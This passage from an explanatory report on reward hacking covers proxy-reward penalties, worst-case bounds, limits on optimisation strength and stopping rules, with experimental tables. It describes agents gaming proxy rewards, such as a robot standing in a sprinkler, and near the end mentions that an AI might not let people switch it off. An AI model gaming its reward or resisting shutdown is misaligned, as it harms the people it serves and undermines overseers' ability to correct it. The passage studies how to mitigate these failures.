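The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the reference policy's. To calculate it, one divides the new policy's frequency of each state and action by the reference policy's, subtracts 1, and averages the results over the new policy's behaviour. It is zero if the policies behave identically, and about 1/q − 1 for a quantilizer. An agent can maximise V minus a penalty proportional to √χ². If the right-hand side is positive for the policy it finds, U has improved too, but there may be no policy that makes the right-hand side positive.

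Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculate the worst case over every U that has correlation r with V:

g_U ≥ r × g_V − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g_V²).

We can derive this geometrically by rescaling V and U so that each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Then U = rV + √(1 − r²)E, where E is an error uncorrelated with V. The new policy's gain in V contributes r × g_V to its gain in U. The total shift in its behaviour has size √χ², and g_V is the part of that shift in V's direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the rest has size √(χ² − g_V²), and in the worst case all of it lowers E.

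The max-min bound is never below the earlier one. If r = cos φ and g_V = √χ² cos θ, the max-min bound is √χ² cos(θ + φ), which exceeds the earlier bound by √χ² tan φ (1 − sin(θ + φ)). Both bounds are positive exactly when θ + φ is below 90 degrees. They therefore show the same policies to be improvements, but the max-min bound guarantees a larger improvement for those policies.

In the 1,000-action example, the correlation between V and U is 0.65. The table shows the change in expected U compared with imitating the base.

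| Agent | Actual change | Quantilizer bound | Laidlaw and colleagues' bound | Liu and colleagues' bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 24 | 24 | 7 | 8 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 36 | 36 | −46 | −39 |
| Maximiser | −949 | −949 | −1,419 | −949 |

The correlation guarantees an improvement only when q is between about 0.26 and 0.74. With q = 0.1, the agent gains 36, but someone who knows only the correlation can't rule out a loss of 39. The quantilizer bound is tighter because it uses more information, namely that V is never too low and that the base's expected cost is 1.

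### Tests of the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their penalty on traffic control and four other tasks. In one, an agent set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, using a proxy that left out political costs. In another, an agent gave insulin to simulated patients, using a proxy that favoured saving money. In a third, they trained a language model against a small reward model, while a larger one supplied the true reward. In the last, a robot watered tomatoes and got extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because all the tomatoes looked watered from there.

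The table gives median true rewards, in thousands for traffic and insulin. The common penalty uses KL divergence to compare the actions that two policies take in the same state. The new one compares how often the policies reach each state and take each action there, using χ² divergence.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | Common penalty | New penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
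| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The agent did worse than the reference policy on every task without a penalty and better on every task with the new penalty, although in the pandemic task it achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Training on the true reward doesn't always find the best policy, as the tomato result shows. The common penalty failed in the insulin task because giving slightly less insulin at each step hardly changes the agent's actions but over time takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

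These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward. Liu and colleagues object that nobody can do this when the true reward is unknown. They instead chose r for their max-min method by its worst-case performance, which gave 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for the pandemic, 0.9 for insulin and 0.4 for the other two tasks. They acknowledge there is no principled way to find the best r.

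Liu and colleagues trained five agents per method on each task and report that their method's agents had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues' method, with competitive true rewards. For the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also drew 1,000 possible reward functions at each of several levels of correlation. Their agents had higher and steadier average rewards across those levels.

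Part of the improvement came from more accurate estimates of how often agents visit each situation. Agents trained with the earlier method still entered some situations that the reference policy never reached, where the correlation places no limit on the loss. Training the network that makes these estimates for longer made such visits much rarer. Another version of the max-min method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It performed best under the worst reward of that form, but its advantage shrank when the reward included features missing from its training.

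### Limiting how hard the agent optimises

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) argues that limits on capability become necessary when an agent is very competent and its reward depends only on outcomes. An agent that knows nothing about the world or about U does little good or harm, like a robot with an untrained controller that falls over and stays there. An agent that knows the world well but maximises an arbitrary reward function may transform the world in ways that are terrible by U. The paper calls a result *catastrophic* if its average true value is below a chosen threshold between the average true values these two agents achieve.

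They then ask how much information about U a proxy needs if a fully capable agent is to stay above the threshold. Let T be the threshold, on a scale where true utility is at most 1. Let ε be the average true value of maximising the best arbitrary reward function, plus half its standard deviation. Let p be the greatest chance that a capable agent has, averaged over possible environments, of bringing about any one chosen outcome. The proxy must then contain at least

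(1/p) × [T log₂(T/ε) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − ε))]

bits of information about U. The factor 1/p appears because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach, and so has to identify acceptable ones for many contingencies.

With T = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and p = one in a billion, the bound is 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, which isn't obviously out of reach. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to need far more. For an agent that maintains software, they suggest that specifying a single outcome, with perhaps millions or billions of contingencies, might take terabytes. But the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. They extend it to groups of outcomes that share a value and argue that this makes little difference, but they leave other forms of generalisation to future work. The bound's relevance in practice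 therefore depends heavily on how much people's judgements about some outcomes reveal about others.

Limiting how hard the agent optimises can make a poor proxy useful. Suppose the agent starts from the policies that are best without any information and follows the exponential formula used earlier for the railway junction, with λ as its optimising power. Marklund and colleagues prove what they call Goldilocks' Law: however few bits the designer can supply, some proxy and some λ above zero give a higher average true value than any uninformed policy. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true value. The formula gives these averages for the 1,000 actions.

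| Optimisation (λ) | Expected V | Expected cost | Expected U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1 | 1.0 | 49.1 |
| 0.01 | 58.2 | 1.6 | 56.7 |
| 0.1 | 90.1 | 10.0 | 80.1 |
| 1 | 99.0 | 95.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 99.9 | 632 | −532 |

Moderate optimisation beats both extremes here, but not with every proxy. As λ increases, expected U changes at a rate equal to the covariance of V and U under the agent's current probabilities. A little optimisation therefore raises expected U if V and U are positively correlated at the start, and lowers it if they are negatively correlated. At the railway junction the covariance is −0.01 when the four settings are equally likely, so expected U fell as soon as optimisation began. The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy and λ exist but doesn't identify them.

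Limiting an agent also limits the good it can do, as Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that designers might instead keep revising the proxy while the agent works, using people's feedback and the agent's own questions about outcomes it is unsure of. Their theorem covers only a proxy fixed in advance, so it doesn't show how well such revision would work.

### Stopping when true utility falls

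Neth considers a stopping rule in which the agent maximises the best available proxy until true utility starts to fall, and people then look for a better proxy and begin again. They need to know only whether things are getting better or worse, not by how much. The content recommender described earlier would stop soon after its midway state. The rule can't guarantee an improvement, because true utility may fall from the start.

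Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a more ambitious rule that repeatedly changes the proxy. At each stage, the proxy covers the features where extra resources would increase true utility the most and the least, while all other features stay constant. Under their assumptions, this leads to the best state. Neth objects that the rule requires measuring every feature and its effect on true utility, and that anyone with those measurements would have little need for a proxy.

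It can be hard to tell even whether true utility is rising or falling. The effects of optimisation may be delayed, and true utility may fall for an unrelated reason, such as a natural disaster. If the agent is an AI system, it must also let people switch it off, and Neth notes that it might not.

Rare losses are also easy to miss. Suppose someone raises λ from 0.1 to 1 in the example and watches the next ten actions. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them is the costly one. In that case, they would see an average utility of about 99 and conclude that things had improved, even though expected true utility had fallen from 80 to 4.
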